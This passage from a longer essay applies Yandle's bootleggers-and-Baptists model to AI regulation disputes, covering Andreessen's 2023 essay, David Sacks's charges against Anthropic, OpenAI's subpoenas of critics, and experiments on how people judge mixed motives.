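People who take the model as an accusation can quote Yandle in support. In 1999 he wrote that bootleggers "grease the political machinery" and that the agriculture secretary had "donned Baptist clothing". In the Hoover Digest he described environmentalists as "running interference and providing cover" for profit-seeking interests. The Cato Institute's *Does Freedom Need Bootleggers* quotes a line from the 2014 book that compares moral appeals without "hidden financial beneficiaries" to a sailboat without a breeze. Adam Smith told Rick Reviews Books that "when we can't see the bootlegger, it doesn't mean they're not there". That is sensible advice for an investigator, but anyone who treats it as proof can suspect every campaign, even when there is no evidence of a bootlegger.

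The covert strategy is also deceitful by definition, since a bootlegger who uses it gives the public a reason that isn't its real one. But the deceit is the bootlegger's. The corn growers used arguments that environmentalists had made respectable, which doesn't make the environmentalists dishonest for using them. In Yandle's account, the bootlegger's money goes to politicians, and a campaigner can provide cover without knowing it.

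A campaigner can join in the deceit, for example by taking a firm's money and denying it, or by repeating a claim she knows the firm made up. But an internal memo from the firm won't prove this unless it records her part in the plan.

### Why not a front group?

Many people who apply the model never explain why a firm would ally itself with real Baptists when it could set up a front group, an organisation that looks independent but works for the firm. A front group would ask for exactly the details the firm wanted and would never walk out over a compromise. Real campaigners can oppose a deal the firm wants, as the tobacco companies found when health groups attacked their 1997 deal.

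Part of the answer is that real campaigners often cost the firm nothing. In the earlier example of a rule worth 100 to the firm, suppose a front group costs 15. If nobody else is campaigning, the group might raise the rule's chance of passing from 10% to 30%. That is worth 20 to the firm, which comes out 5 ahead. If a real campaign has already raised the chance to 40%, a front group might add only five percentage points. That is worth 5, so the firm would lose 10. If reporters exposed the group, the chance could fall below where it started.

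A front group could be the firm's better option if it were cheap, or if the real campaigners wanted the wrong rule, such as a ban on drinking when the firm needs a ban on sales. Anyone applying the model therefore has to compare the options in each case. The comparison also weakens the accusation of a secret alliance, because a firm that can get a real campaign's help for free has less reason to contact the campaigners.

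## How AI critics turned the model into an accusation

In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen brought Yandle's model to a large audience with *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay on the website of his venture capital firm, a16z (Andreessen, 2023). Andreessen predicts that AI will improve almost everything people care about, so he has to explain why so many people fear it. He calls the fear a "moral panic" and says such panics can inflate a legitimate concern until nobody can deal with it sensibly. He writes that the people who want new rules all present themselves as selfless, and he asks whether they really are and whether they are right.

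Andreessen begins by keeping these questions apart. By the end of his discussion of whether AI might kill everyone, he has run them together.

### What Andreessen took from Yandle

Andreessen is at first more generous than Yandle about the Baptists' sincerity. Yandle allowed that a Baptist might not believe his own case, but Andreessen defines Baptists as true believers: "strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it." His bootleggers are the heads of AI companies, who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source software, which anyone can use and modify.

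Andreessen then argues that the bootleggers usually win. After the 2008 financial crisis, reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", and Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act. He says the big banks took over the reform and are now much larger. He writes that the Baptists provide cover for this sort of thing "even when the Baptists are right".

Up to this point Andreessen has not accused anyone who worries about AI of lying, but he has already made both groups look worse than they do in Yandle's version. Yandle's Baptists want the bars closed on Sunday, and they succeed. Andreessen's are "naive ideologues" who end up wondering what went wrong, which may describe some reformers but isn't something the model predicts in general. His bootleggers are "manipulative and venal", while Yandle's only have to profit. Weyerhaeuser made a lot of money from the protection of the spotted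 owl, and it could have done so without manipulating anybody.

Andreessen also replaces Yandle's Sunday-closing laws with national Prohibition. He wasn't the first, since Yandle's grandson set the story in the 1920s, but the change affects what the word "bootlegger" suggests. Yandle's moonshiner also broke the law, but he was a local nuisance who wanted one day a week without competition from legal bars. Under Prohibition there were no legal bars, and the bootleggers who come to mind are gangsters. Confino (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'* that Andreessen described the bootleggers as organised crime on a podcast that July.

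Prohibition is also a worse example of the model. Confino mentions that historians of the Mob generally believe modern organised crime in the United States began with Prohibition. If they are right, many of the famous bootleggers went into business because of the ban, so they can hardly have helped to bring it about. The comparison with AI companies is also awkward because gangsters profit by breaking the rules, while the companies Andreessen has in mind would profit by obeying them. On the podcast he said they wanted a "government-protected cartel" in which nobody could compete without "fleets of lawyers". When Confino asked which companies Andreessen meant, a spokesperson for Andreessen's firm declined to give examples.

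### From "probably" to "actually"

Immediately after defining the two groups, Andreessen writes that "a cynic would suggest" that some apparent Baptists are also bootleggers, because their universities, think tanks, activist groups or media outlets pay them to attack AI. He adds that anyone who receives a salary or a grant to "foster AI panic" is "probably a Bootlegger".

A few paragraphs later, Andreessen drops both the cynic and the word "probably", and writes in his own voice that "some of the Baptists are actually Bootleggers". He names the professions he means, including AI safety experts, AI ethicists and AI risk researchers. The change from "also" to "actually" strengthens the charge, because someone who is also a bootlegger might still pass the polygraph test, while "actually" suggests that the person was never a Baptist.

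These researchers don't fit his own definition very well. He wrote that bootleggers profit when new restrictions shield them from competitors. A think tank researcher draws her salary while people are worried about AI, whether or not any restriction passes, and she might have to look for another job if a good law ended the worry. Someone who sells safety audits that a new law would require fits the definition much better.

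One of Andreessen's two other explanations is for people who warn about AI while building or funding it. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer, who led the development of the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." On this view, a researcher who says her invention might destroy the world is boasting about its importance. Andreessen tells readers to watch what such people do and ignore what they say. He is still accusing them of bad faith, but the alleged motive is vanity instead of money.

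Andreessen's other explanation is that AI risk has become a cult. He compares it to religious movements that expect the end of the world, and says its members have "whipped themselves into a frenzy". This is rude, but he isn't accusing them of lying, since cult members would be expected to believe what they say.

He could mean that some advocates are paid, others are vain, and others belong to the cult, but he doesn't say how to tell which explanation applies to whom. A reader can therefore use whichever one is convenient to dismiss a particular advocate, including one who is sincere, unpaid and has never built anything.

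### Does he keep to the arguments?

Between the two passages about bootleggers, Andreessen writes that it "isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives". He promises to consider the arguments on their merits, and sometimes does. His section on jobs is nearly all economics. On extinction, he argues that AI has no goals of its own because it is not alive, and that the people who fear it offer no testable hypothesis.

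Andreessen defended these arguments at more length in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*. The interviewer, Ben Thompson, asked what testable hypothesis supported Andreessen's own side. Andreessen replied by asking whether existing systems were seizing control of their computers. He also said he would change his mind if an AI began doing devious things on its own initiative, such as hiring a hitman to kill him. Readers can judge these answers without knowing anything about Andreessen's investments.

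In roughly half of his essay's section on extinction, Andreessen criticizes the people who fear it. He introduces this part by saying that he will do something he "would normally not do" and question their motives. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs points out in his notes on the essay that Andreessen had already called other people venal and manipulative.

His excuse for questioning the Baptists' motives is that their position is so extreme and unscientific. Their motives can't show that it is, so he needs arguments. If those arguments succeed, he has already answered the Baptists, and their motives could only help explain how they went wrong. He does give arguments, as he promised, but he spends about as much space on motives, which by his own account were not supposed to settle anything.

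### The salary argument

Andreessen never explains exactly how a salary bears on someone's honesty. He writes that AI risk experts "are paid to be doomers, and their statements should be processed appropriately". The most natural way to turn this into an argument for bad faith is:

1. AI safety researchers earn money by warning about AI.
2. People who earn money by saying something say it for the money.
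3. So the researchers' warnings are not sincere.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true. Someone can say a thing for the money and also believe it, like a paid preacher who believes his sermons. The argument works only if we also assume that people who speak for money don't believe what they say, which is more or less the conclusion.

Some safety researchers do earn money by warning about AI, since campaign groups employ people to do that. Others are paid to study AI, and may find good news or bad. When Andreessen writes about people whose universities pay them to attack AI, he links to a Stanford report, but Jacobs found that it described many benefits as well as some causes for concern. Some people also warn about AI without being paid to. Andreessen links to a news story about one of them, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who had just quit his job at Google.

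The claim that people who are paid to say something say it because of the money is much too broad. Cancer researchers are paid to find out what causes cancer and to tell people to avoid it, so the claim would imply that their warnings about cigarettes were insincere.

If a financial stake shows that a person is insincere, opponents of regulation are suspect too. A think-tank analyst paid to argue against AI rules would be as suspect as one paid to argue for them. So would Yandle, who accepted an e-cigarette company's money for a study of the e-cigarette market, and Andreessen, whose firm invests in technology start-ups and who sat on Meta's board when he wrote the essay. Andreessen is not a bootlegger by his own definition, because he would gain from the absence of restrictions, but he still has a financial stake in the outcome.

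Thompson politely raised this with Andreessen, saying he was wary of interviewing venture capitalists because they tend to "talk one's book", or promote whatever they have invested in. Andreessen joked that Thompson's other guests were no doubt "pure as the driven snow". Almost everyone who knows a lot about a technology has some stake in it, so this was a fair reply, and AI safety researchers could make it too.

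A defender of Andreessen could say that cancer research is different. A cancer researcher who finds that a chemical is harmless can publish the result and keep her job, while an employee of a group that exists to warn about AI would probably lose theirs for announcing that AI is safe. This is a much better argument, but it concerns who gets to speak, and each speaker may still be sincere.

Suppose that 1,000 researchers think hard about AI and 50 conclude that it will probably cause a catastrophe. A wealthy donor then pays 40 of the 50 to write and give interviews full time. The public hears from these 40 every day and hardly ever from the other 950, so people may come to think that most experts are worried. That impression is wrong, even though all 40 believed what they said before the donor had heard of them. A donor who preferred optimists could create the opposite impression just as easily.

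In this example the belief comes before the payment, and Dario Amodei describes his own career in the same order. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he worked on AI's risks as early as 2016, "long before Anthropic was founded". If so, Anthropic's profits can't explain why he began to worry, though they could still affect which remedies he now favors.

People can also be paid to work on AI safety before they believe in the danger. A young graduate might join a safety organisation because it was hiring, spend two years surrounded by worried colleagues, and come to share their worry. For an outsider, her belief is weaker evidence about AI than Amodei's would be, because she might have absorbed the opposite view at a different company. But she is still sincere when she states it.

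To show that someone is warning about AI only for the money, a critic would have to show that the warnings depend on the money. Andreessen gives no example of this, such as an advocate who told friends that the danger was nonsense or who stopped worrying when their grant ran out.

The salary does give people a reason to check what a researcher says, find out who funds the work, and ask what researchers without that funding think. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, makes a similarly limited claim when it argues that Amodei's stake in the industry justifies "a modicum of skepticism about his motivations". If this is all Andreessen meant by processing statements "appropriately", he was right, but it doesn't justify calling the researchers bootleggers.

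### Sacks and Anthropic in 2025

Andreessen began with two groups, but later critics often used only one. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a speech about his fears. "We are growing extremely powerful systems that we do not fully understand," he wrote. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, responded on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

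Sacks did not use Yandle's terms, but his accusation most resembles what Smith and Yandle call the covert strategy, in which a bootlegger adopts a Baptist's language. In his account, Anthropic spreads the fear itself, rather than relying on a separate group of believers for cover, and then profits from the laws that follow. Sincerity therefore matters much more than in the usual version of the model. A bootlegger with real Baptists beside him can profit whatever he believes, but "fear-mongering" suggests that Anthropic exaggerates the danger on purpose.

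The main evidence on Sacks's side was that Anthropic supported regulation. In *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, Zeff (2025) of TechCrunch notes that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to endorse SB 53, a California law that makes large AI companies report on safety. Sacks complained that such laws would bury small start-ups in paperwork. SB 53 is a weak example, because its reporting requirements apply to large companies, including Anthropic. According to Lawfare, Amodei has also repeatedly argued for lighter burdens on smaller companies that are not working at the frontier.

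Two reporters who knew Anthropic's leaders or had heard them speak thought Sacks was wrong about their motives. Zeff heard Clark's speech in person and found it genuine. He added that a truly sophisticated strategy probably wouldn't involve making an enemy of the federal government. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, drew on years of listening to corporate nonsense and judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". These impressions could be mistaken. Zeff's remark about strategy is more useful, because when a company keeps saying something that hurts its interests, outsiders have some reason to think it is sincere. This isn't conclusive, since Anthropic might have expected to gain more in California than it lost in Washington.

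Amodei publicly rejected the accusation within a week. He also said he shared Vice President JD Vance's hope for AI that benefits people (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, took Anthropic's side.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In the same week, a different accusation became public. OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, demanding documents or testimony, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Elon Musk was then suing OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its nonprofit mission, and OpenAI wanted to know whether he or Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was behind the critics.

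Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company became suspicious when several organisations opposed its restructuring after Musk sued. One of them, Encode, had filed a brief supporting Musk's case. Kwon said this raised questions about "who was funding them and whether there was any coordination".

Kwon did not use Yandle's terms either, but Musk would clearly be the bootlegger, since he owns a rival company, xAI, and would gain if OpenAI stumbled. The nonprofits would be the Baptists. In the remarks Zeff quotes, however, Kwon does not point to any payment or message between them. Encode openly took Musk's side in a court brief. The other nonprofits' criticism of the restructuring is what one would expect from tacit alignment.

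Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, described a sheriff's deputy arriving with a subpoena as he and his wife sat down to dinner. "Elon isn't involved with Encode," he wrote in a post that Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reproduces. He also accused OpenAI of bad faith, because he believed it was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics and suggest that Musk was behind all of them.

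Tyler Johnston also received a subpoena. He is the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, which had helped produce a critical report on OpenAI (Field 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, The Verge). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs another safety nonprofit, told Zeff that OpenAI seemed convinced its critics were part of a Musk-led conspiracy. He thought this implausible because much of the AI safety community also criticizes Musk's xAI. That is a good argument against the idea that Musk controls the whole movement, but he could still have funded one group.

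OpenAI defended the subpoenas as ordinary legal work. According to The Decoder, Kwon told critics that the subpoenas were meant to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors, and that having a sheriff deliver them was standard procedure. OpenAI's approach was proper in one respect, because payments and private messages are the right evidence to look for when someone suspects a secret arrangement.

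OpenAI also asked for Calvin's private communications about SB 53, the California safety law, and Johnston's communications with journalists, which makes the request harder to defend. A lawyer could argue that evidence of coordination might turn up anywhere. But OpenAI would also learn from those messages what its critics were planning, so Calvin's suspicion is easier to understand. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and added that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so. OpenAI was paying him at the time, so he doesn't fit the salary argument well.

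### Sacks and Amodei's plan in 2026

By June 2026, the accusation against Anthropic was familiar enough for reporters to predict. When Amodei proposed mandatory testing of advanced AI that month, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that the company wanted to lock in its dominance or was using frightening scenarios as marketing.

Amodei responded to this way of thinking in an exchange on X that August. He described a Silicon Valley shorthand that equates regulation with regulatory capture, and regulatory capture with concentrated power. He called it "an overly simplified picture of the world" and pointed out that many people elsewhere see regulation as a limit on corporate power.

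Sacks's criticism became more specific that autumn. In September he said the AI companies were free to slow down but should not ask for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks preferred product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products do, to a system of government approval. In October he objected to a safety bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill applied to AI models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of total calculation. According to *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026), he conceded that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies" but warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

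A fixed threshold that covers a few giants at first would eventually cover many small companies too if computing kept getting cheaper. Suppose that training a model at the threshold costs $20 million today, and that the price of computing halves every two years. After six years the same training would cost $2.5 million, which many more start-ups could afford. Congress could keep small companies exempt by raising the threshold over time, without anyone having to decide whether Anthropic's fears were real.

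At the end of November 2026, Amodei published a plan for laws that would slow the development of the most powerful AI. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Sacks called it "regulatory capture". He argued that the plan imposed "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that it would not work for the many small, custom models that businesses were starting to use. VandeHei and Allen also give the safety advocates' usual answer, that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards.

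Sacks again did not mention Baptists or bootleggers, but his point about fixed costs is closer to Yandle's model than his charge of "fear-mongering" was. It is the argument about raising rivals' costs, which can be tested by working out which companies the law would cover and how much they would have to spend. It could be correct even if Amodei believes every word of his plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but still doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. But the phrase "regulatory capture" doesn't distinguish the argument about costs from the charge of bad faith, so people who had heard Sacks accuse Anthropic of fear-mongering a year earlier could easily take it as the same accusation.

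## Why defenders of AI safety hear an insult

In his notes on Andreessen's essay, Alan Jacobs wrote, "If you really want to insult someone, call him a Baptist." Jacobs does not campaign for AI safety, and he says he sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone. But he thought Andreessen's response to people who fear AI was mostly name-calling. In Jacobs's summary, Andreessen treated anyone with reservations about AI as hysterical and paranoid, "venal and manipulative", or a member of a cult.

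Other people have defended safety advocates since then, and their replies deny quite different things:

| Reply | Does it answer Andreessen's essay? | Does it answer Yandle's model? |
|---|---|---|
| Advocates mean what they say | Yes, where he says that some Baptists are really bootleggers | No, because the model allows for sincere Baptists |
| Advocates don't work with the companies | No, because he doesn't claim that they do | No, because the two groups need no contact |
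| The companies wouldn't gain | Yes, where he predicts a cartel | Yes, if it is true |
| Motives don't settle the argument | Yes, where he attacks motives | No, because the model doesn't address whether the danger is real |

Denying coordination answers neither of them. Nathan Calvin's statement that Elon Musk had nothing to do with his nonprofit, Encode, was the right reply to OpenAI, which suspected a link between the two.

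### Hinton's resignation

Many defenders reply that advocates are sincere. For example, in 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies didn't want to compete with open-source AI, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Geoffrey Hinton responded on X that Ng was alleging a big-tech conspiracy, and cited his own departure from Google as evidence against it: "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat." Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) reports the exchange.

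Hinton's resignation is decent evidence that he believes what he says, because a man spreading fear on Google's behalf would have had little reason to leave. It is slightly weaker evidence than his post suggests. At 77 he explained that he had always planned to retire at 75 and "was leaving Google anyway", but had timed his departure so that he could talk to the *New York Times* (Zhao, in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*). Leaving may therefore have been only a small sacrifice, though he still chose to spend his retirement warning about AI.

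Ng had accused companies and hadn't named Hinton. Hinton's resignation can't show what Google's lobbyists were doing or whether another company was exaggerating the danger.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, took Ng's side but made a different accusation. He told Hinton that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open-source code. Hinton's resignation doesn't answer this charge, because by saying "inadvertently" LeCun had more or less granted that Hinton was sincere. The resignation may even have made the problem LeCun described worse. Legislators are more likely to trust a scientist who has left Google than one on its payroll, which would make Hinton's arguments more useful to a company that wanted strict rules.

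Other proofs of sincerity have the same limitation. Suppose an engineer gives up shares worth $2 million so that she can criticise her old employer, then campaigns for a law that makes every AI company spend $5 million a year on safety tests. Few people would give up that much money for a cause they didn't believe in, but the law would be much harder on a start-up than on a large company, whatever she believes. The same would be true if she had warned about AI for twenty years before anybody made money from it.

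Some of Jack Clark's defenders appealed to his sincerity when David Sacks attacked him in October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, called Clark's speech "sincere, excellent" in *AI #138 Part 2*. That defense answers the charge of fear-mongering but leaves open whether Anthropic would profit from the laws it supported.

Clark's reply answered neither point. He called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. But a company can agree with a government about most things and still profit from a law they disagree about. Clark may have been answering another complaint, because Sacks had also described Anthropic as a consistent "foe of the Trump administration", as Zeff reports.

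On the *All-In* podcast in March 2026, Sacks allowed that Anthropic's motives might be ideological. He still called its policy regulatory capture, arguing that it "plays into the hands of the big companies" and keeps new ones out. This is a loose use of "capture", because a rule can help large companies even if they didn't steer it that way. But Sacks had at least separated the rule's effect from the motive behind it, and little of his case depended on bad faith. Readers could easily have missed this, because MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group, reported his remarks under a headline about Anthropic's "regulatory plot".

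Some people who worry about AI make the same distinction. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety whom Albergotti quotes, agrees that Anthropic's employees are genuinely concerned. He still calls its mission hypocritical, partly because the company benefits from presenting safety as a problem.

### Would the companies gain?

Amodei did address the model in August 2026, when he wrote on X that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. According to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026), his evidence is that many of the rules Anthropic has favoured exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets, or cover only the most advanced models. If so, those rules raise Anthropic's costs but not a start-up's, which is the reverse of raising rivals' costs.

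Somebody still has to check this for each law. An exemption for small companies does little for a medium-sized one about to outgrow it. Amodei also wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models", which people can download and run for themselves, while dealing with their particular risks. Anthropic's customers could switch to such models, so the company has a commercial stake in how much room the rules leave. But people can answer these questions by looking at what a law contains, without knowing what Amodei privately thinks.

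Large companies have also opposed laws that critics said would enrich them. In 2024 many opponents of SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill, called it an attempt at regulatory capture by the big AI companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. It seems unlikely that three companies with large policy departments all failed to notice that the bill would make them richer. Still, companies sometimes misjudge their interests, and the bill did have some industry support, including from Musk's xAI.

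Kahn concedes that large firms may gain from a rule but denies that this settles whether the rule is worthwhile. He compares AI companies to restaurants. Large chains probably comply with food-safety rules more easily than small restaurants do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and its diners are better off with the rules. The comparison is imperfect because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, so AI might be left with much less competition. But Kahn is right that a rule can help a large company and still be worth having. Yandle's model doesn't contradict this, because it only explains why rules pass and last.

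### Jacobs on name-calling

Jacobs made the fourth kind of reply, that motives don't settle the argument. He complained that Andreessen's "festival of namecalling and abuse" had distracted readers from the question of whether AI will kill everyone, and that shouting "YOU'RE IN A CULT" does not answer it. This is true, because even if everyone who feared AI belonged to a cult, they could still be right.

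Jacobs went too far when he added that Andreessen "just called names". Andreessen had also made an argument, though a poor one, that AI has no goals because it isn't alive. Jacobs was fairer about the section on jobs, where he praised Andreessen for "actually addressing the question" and asked for more of that.

Jacobs also attacked Andreessen's honesty, calling his description of the Stanford report "a plain old lie". The description was misleading, but Jacobs gives no evidence that Andreessen knew it was misleading, and Andreessen may not have read the report carefully. In a later note, Jacobs objected to impugning people's motives, although he had already done so himself.

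### Bootleggers, Baptists and parents

Some of the offence comes from the names. A bootlegger is ordinarily a criminal, and few people hearing the term for the first time will guess that it can mean a company that lobbied openly for a law and then obeyed it. Calling a computer scientist a "Baptist" suggests that she believes in the danger as a matter of faith.

Andreessen included this suggestion in his definition, where Baptists feel "deeply and emotionally, if not rationally" that society needs new rules. Yandle's model has no such condition. The environmentalists who welcomed the scrubber law would have been Baptists even if they had excellent data on coal smoke. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, made the religious comparison without mentioning Baptists when she said in 2023 that people who called AI an existential threat were pushing a "quasi-religious ideology",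 which large technology companies were using to promote their products.

Better names for the groups in Yandle's model would remove some of the insult, but not all of it. In the earlier example, parents want filters on factory chimneys and a company makes the filters. Yandle could have called his model "filter-makers and parents" without changing its predictions, and few parents would object to being called parents. But these parents might still be annoyed to hear that their campaign was making somebody rich and that they hadn't noticed.

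Reactions to the phrase also depend on who usually uses it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published Smith and Yandle's book, and free-market organisations such as the Independent Institute, the John Locke Foundation and R Street have done much to spread the idea. Someone who has heard it only from opponents of regulation will naturally expect an attack whenever it comes up.

This has led some people to dismiss the model as a libertarian catchphrase. They have a point. Its proponents have collected many examples, but nobody seems to have tested systematically whether rules with both kinds of supporter pass or survive more often than other rules. Being easy to remember has probably helped the phrase more than the evidence has. But the model could still be true, and people who aren't libertarians also find its logic useful. Whittaker and others, for example, argue that talk of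 extinction benefits large companies by distracting the public from copyright theft and lost jobs. Rejecting the model because of who likes it would repeat Andreessen's mistake about salaries.

### Lying, self-deception and naivety

A careful speaker who replaced "Baptists" and "bootleggers" with friendlier names would still be telling advocates that companies may be using them. Whether this accuses the advocates of anything depends on which of three charges the speaker means.

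A liar says what she doesn't believe. A person who deceives herself does believe it, but mainly because the belief suits her. A naive person may have excellent reasons for her belief but not see who will profit from the rule she wants.

An advocate might campaign for a law requiring a licence to train large AI models. If she tells her friends that the danger is nonsense, she is lying. If she came to believe in the danger when a safety organisation hired her, and has avoided awkward evidence ever since, she is probably deceiving herself. If she has never thought about which companies could afford the licence, she is naive, even if AI is as dangerous as she thinks.

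Critics have made all of these charges. Ng accused companies of something close to lying, and LeCun accused Hinton and Bengio of naivety. Andreessen accused some advocates of taking money to spread panic and others of joining a cult, and he called the Baptists in general "naive ideologues". People who hear him say "Baptist" can't easily tell which charge he means, and they may naturally suspect the worst one.

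Baptists don't have to be naive or dishonest for Yandle's model to apply, though the model comes closest to the charge of naivety, since its Baptists may overlook the details that make a rule profitable. A Baptist can know exactly who will profit from a ban on Sunday liquor sales and still decide that the ban is worth it. The Arkansas churches that formed coalitions with liquor stores, for example, presumably knew who was paying for most of the campaign.

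Naivety is a milder charge than lying, though safety advocates may not find it so. Much of their work consists of imagining how well-meant plans go wrong, so telling an advocate that she has missed an obvious consequence of her own plan amounts to calling her bad at her job. She also can't refute the charge by insisting that she is sincere, because a naive person would be sincere too. She would do better to name the companies that stand to gain and explain why she supports the law anyway.

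### How people judge mixed motives

Psychologists have found some reasons why a remark about profit might sound like an attack on someone's character. None of the experiments below tested Yandle's model or concerned arguments about AI, so they can only suggest why defenders of AI safety may hear an insult.

Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, studied 661 American Democrats and Republicans, 995 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians. In the first of their five studies, 285 Americans used seven-point scales to rate how far love or hate motivated either their own political party or the opposing one (Pacific Standard, *Love and Hate in Israel and Palestine*). People tended to think that their own side was fighting out of love for its members and the other side out of hatred. The pattern did not depend on which party people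 belonged to, according to the paper's *Supporting Information*.

Eleven years later, Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, noted that nobody had replicated this result. They surveyed 635 Democrats and Republicans and found that those who felt more threatened by the other party judged its motives more negatively, but didn't judge their own party's motives more positively. The survey can't show whether feeling threatened caused the suspicion or resulted from it.

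Both sides in the AI debate have reason to feel threatened. A safety advocate may think the policies the investor favors could get everyone killed, and the investor may think the advocate's law would ruin his companies. If they behave like the partisans in the survey, each will be quick to think badly of the other. But the psychologists asked about love and hate, and the dispute over AI is more often about principle and money.

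*Tainted Altruism* (Newman and Cain, 2014) deals more closely with money, though one of its four experiments tested a romantic motive. In that experiment, 162 adults read about a man who volunteered at a woman's workplace to win her affection. Some read that she worked at a homeless shelter, some that she worked at a coffee shop, and some read both versions. People who read only one version rated the man's morality on a nine-point scale, giving him 4.75 at the shelter and 5.62 at the coffee shop. His motive was equally selfish in both versions, and at the shelter he had at least helped the homeless. People who read both versions rated the two men about equally, so the lower rating for the man at the shelter seems to depend on readers having nothing to compare him with.

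Another experiment used the clothing chain Gap, which had promised half the profits from certain products to the fight against HIV/AIDS and malaria. People who read about the donation rated Gap's morality 7.12 out of 9. The rating fell to 5.93 when people were also told that Gap kept the other half, even though the original description already implied this. It rose back to 6.91 when they were further reminded that Gap didn't have to give anything.

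Something similar could happen when an economist says that Anthropic would gain from a safety law. He may only mean to describe the law's effect on costs. If his listeners react as the Gap readers did, they will think less of Anthropic's morals anyway, and its defenders will respond to an accusation he didn't make.

The same bias could also harm the public. In a third experiment, 93 people imagined choosing a promoter for a fundraising drive. One promoter charged a flat $10,000, and the other took a percentage but usually raised more. People who imagined running a charity would give up about $173,000 on average before hiring the promoter who took a percentage, compared with about $59,000 for those who imagined running a corporation. Voters might likewise reject a useful safety law because they dislike the company that would profit from it.

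In *Social Rewards Protection Theory*, Hafenbrädl (2026) repeated the homeless-shelter experiment with 798 Americans and found the same effect. They rated the man at the shelter lower (4.63) than the man at the coffee shop (5.33). Hafenbrädl thinks people reserve praise for those who make a sacrifice, and that anyone who seems to claim praise without making a sacrifice looks like a cheat.

Another experiment, with 601 people, shows how this can make an honest person look deceitful. The owner of a beach resort, who cared only about money, cleaned up a nearby beach. People rated his deceptiveness 5.34 out of 9 if he advertised the clean-up, even though the advertising was true, and 3.63 if he kept quiet about it. An owner who renovated his kitchen instead got 3.11. An AI company that advertises real safety work might get the same reaction. However, the people in the experiment knew that the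 owner was selfish, whereas people disagree about whether AI companies are.

Openness about the benefit seems to help. When the volunteer told the woman at the outset that he was there because he wanted to date her, the gap between the shelter and the coffee shop disappeared. In an experiment with 1,195 people, the owner of a drug company asked investors for a loan and told them she would give her new medicine to the poor for free. People rated her morality 6.32 out of 9 if she left out the $7 million profit she expected, and 7.99 if she mentioned it. An owner with the same profit and no plan to help the poor got 7.45. An AI company that supports a safety law might do better to say how much it expects to gain before its critics do.

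## People who believe in the risk and also profit

One person can fill both roles in Yandle's model. Suppose a pharmacist whose father died of lung cancer campaigns for a ban on flavoured cigarettes. She also sells nicotine patches, and will sell more if the ban passes. She is a Baptist because she publicly argues for the ban on moral grounds, and a bootlegger because she will make money from it.

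### Classifying a role and judging a person

Anyone can classify the pharmacist by reading her leaflets and looking at her sales figures. To judge her motives, one would have to know what she would do if the profit or the belief disappeared:

| If the ban earned her nothing | If she thought the ban did no good | What moves her |
|---|---|---|
| She would still campaign | She would stop | The belief |
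| She would stop | She would still campaign | The profit |
| She would still campaign | She would still campaign | Either one is enough |
| She would stop | She would stop | She needs both |

The charge of bad faith fits only the second row. Even there the campaigner may not be lying, because she can believe the ban will save lives but campaign for it for another reason. In the third row, it makes no sense to ask which motive is the real one. The fourth row probably describes many companies, which won't lobby for a rule they consider pointless or for one that would ruin them.

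The leaflets and the sales figures are the same in all four rows. Most of the confusion about motives in AI policy comes from overlooking this. A critic sees that a company would gain from a rule, which is enough to call it a bootlegger, but also concludes that its warnings are fake. The company's defenders reply that the warnings are sincere, as if that meant the company would not gain.

### Yandle on Sam Altman

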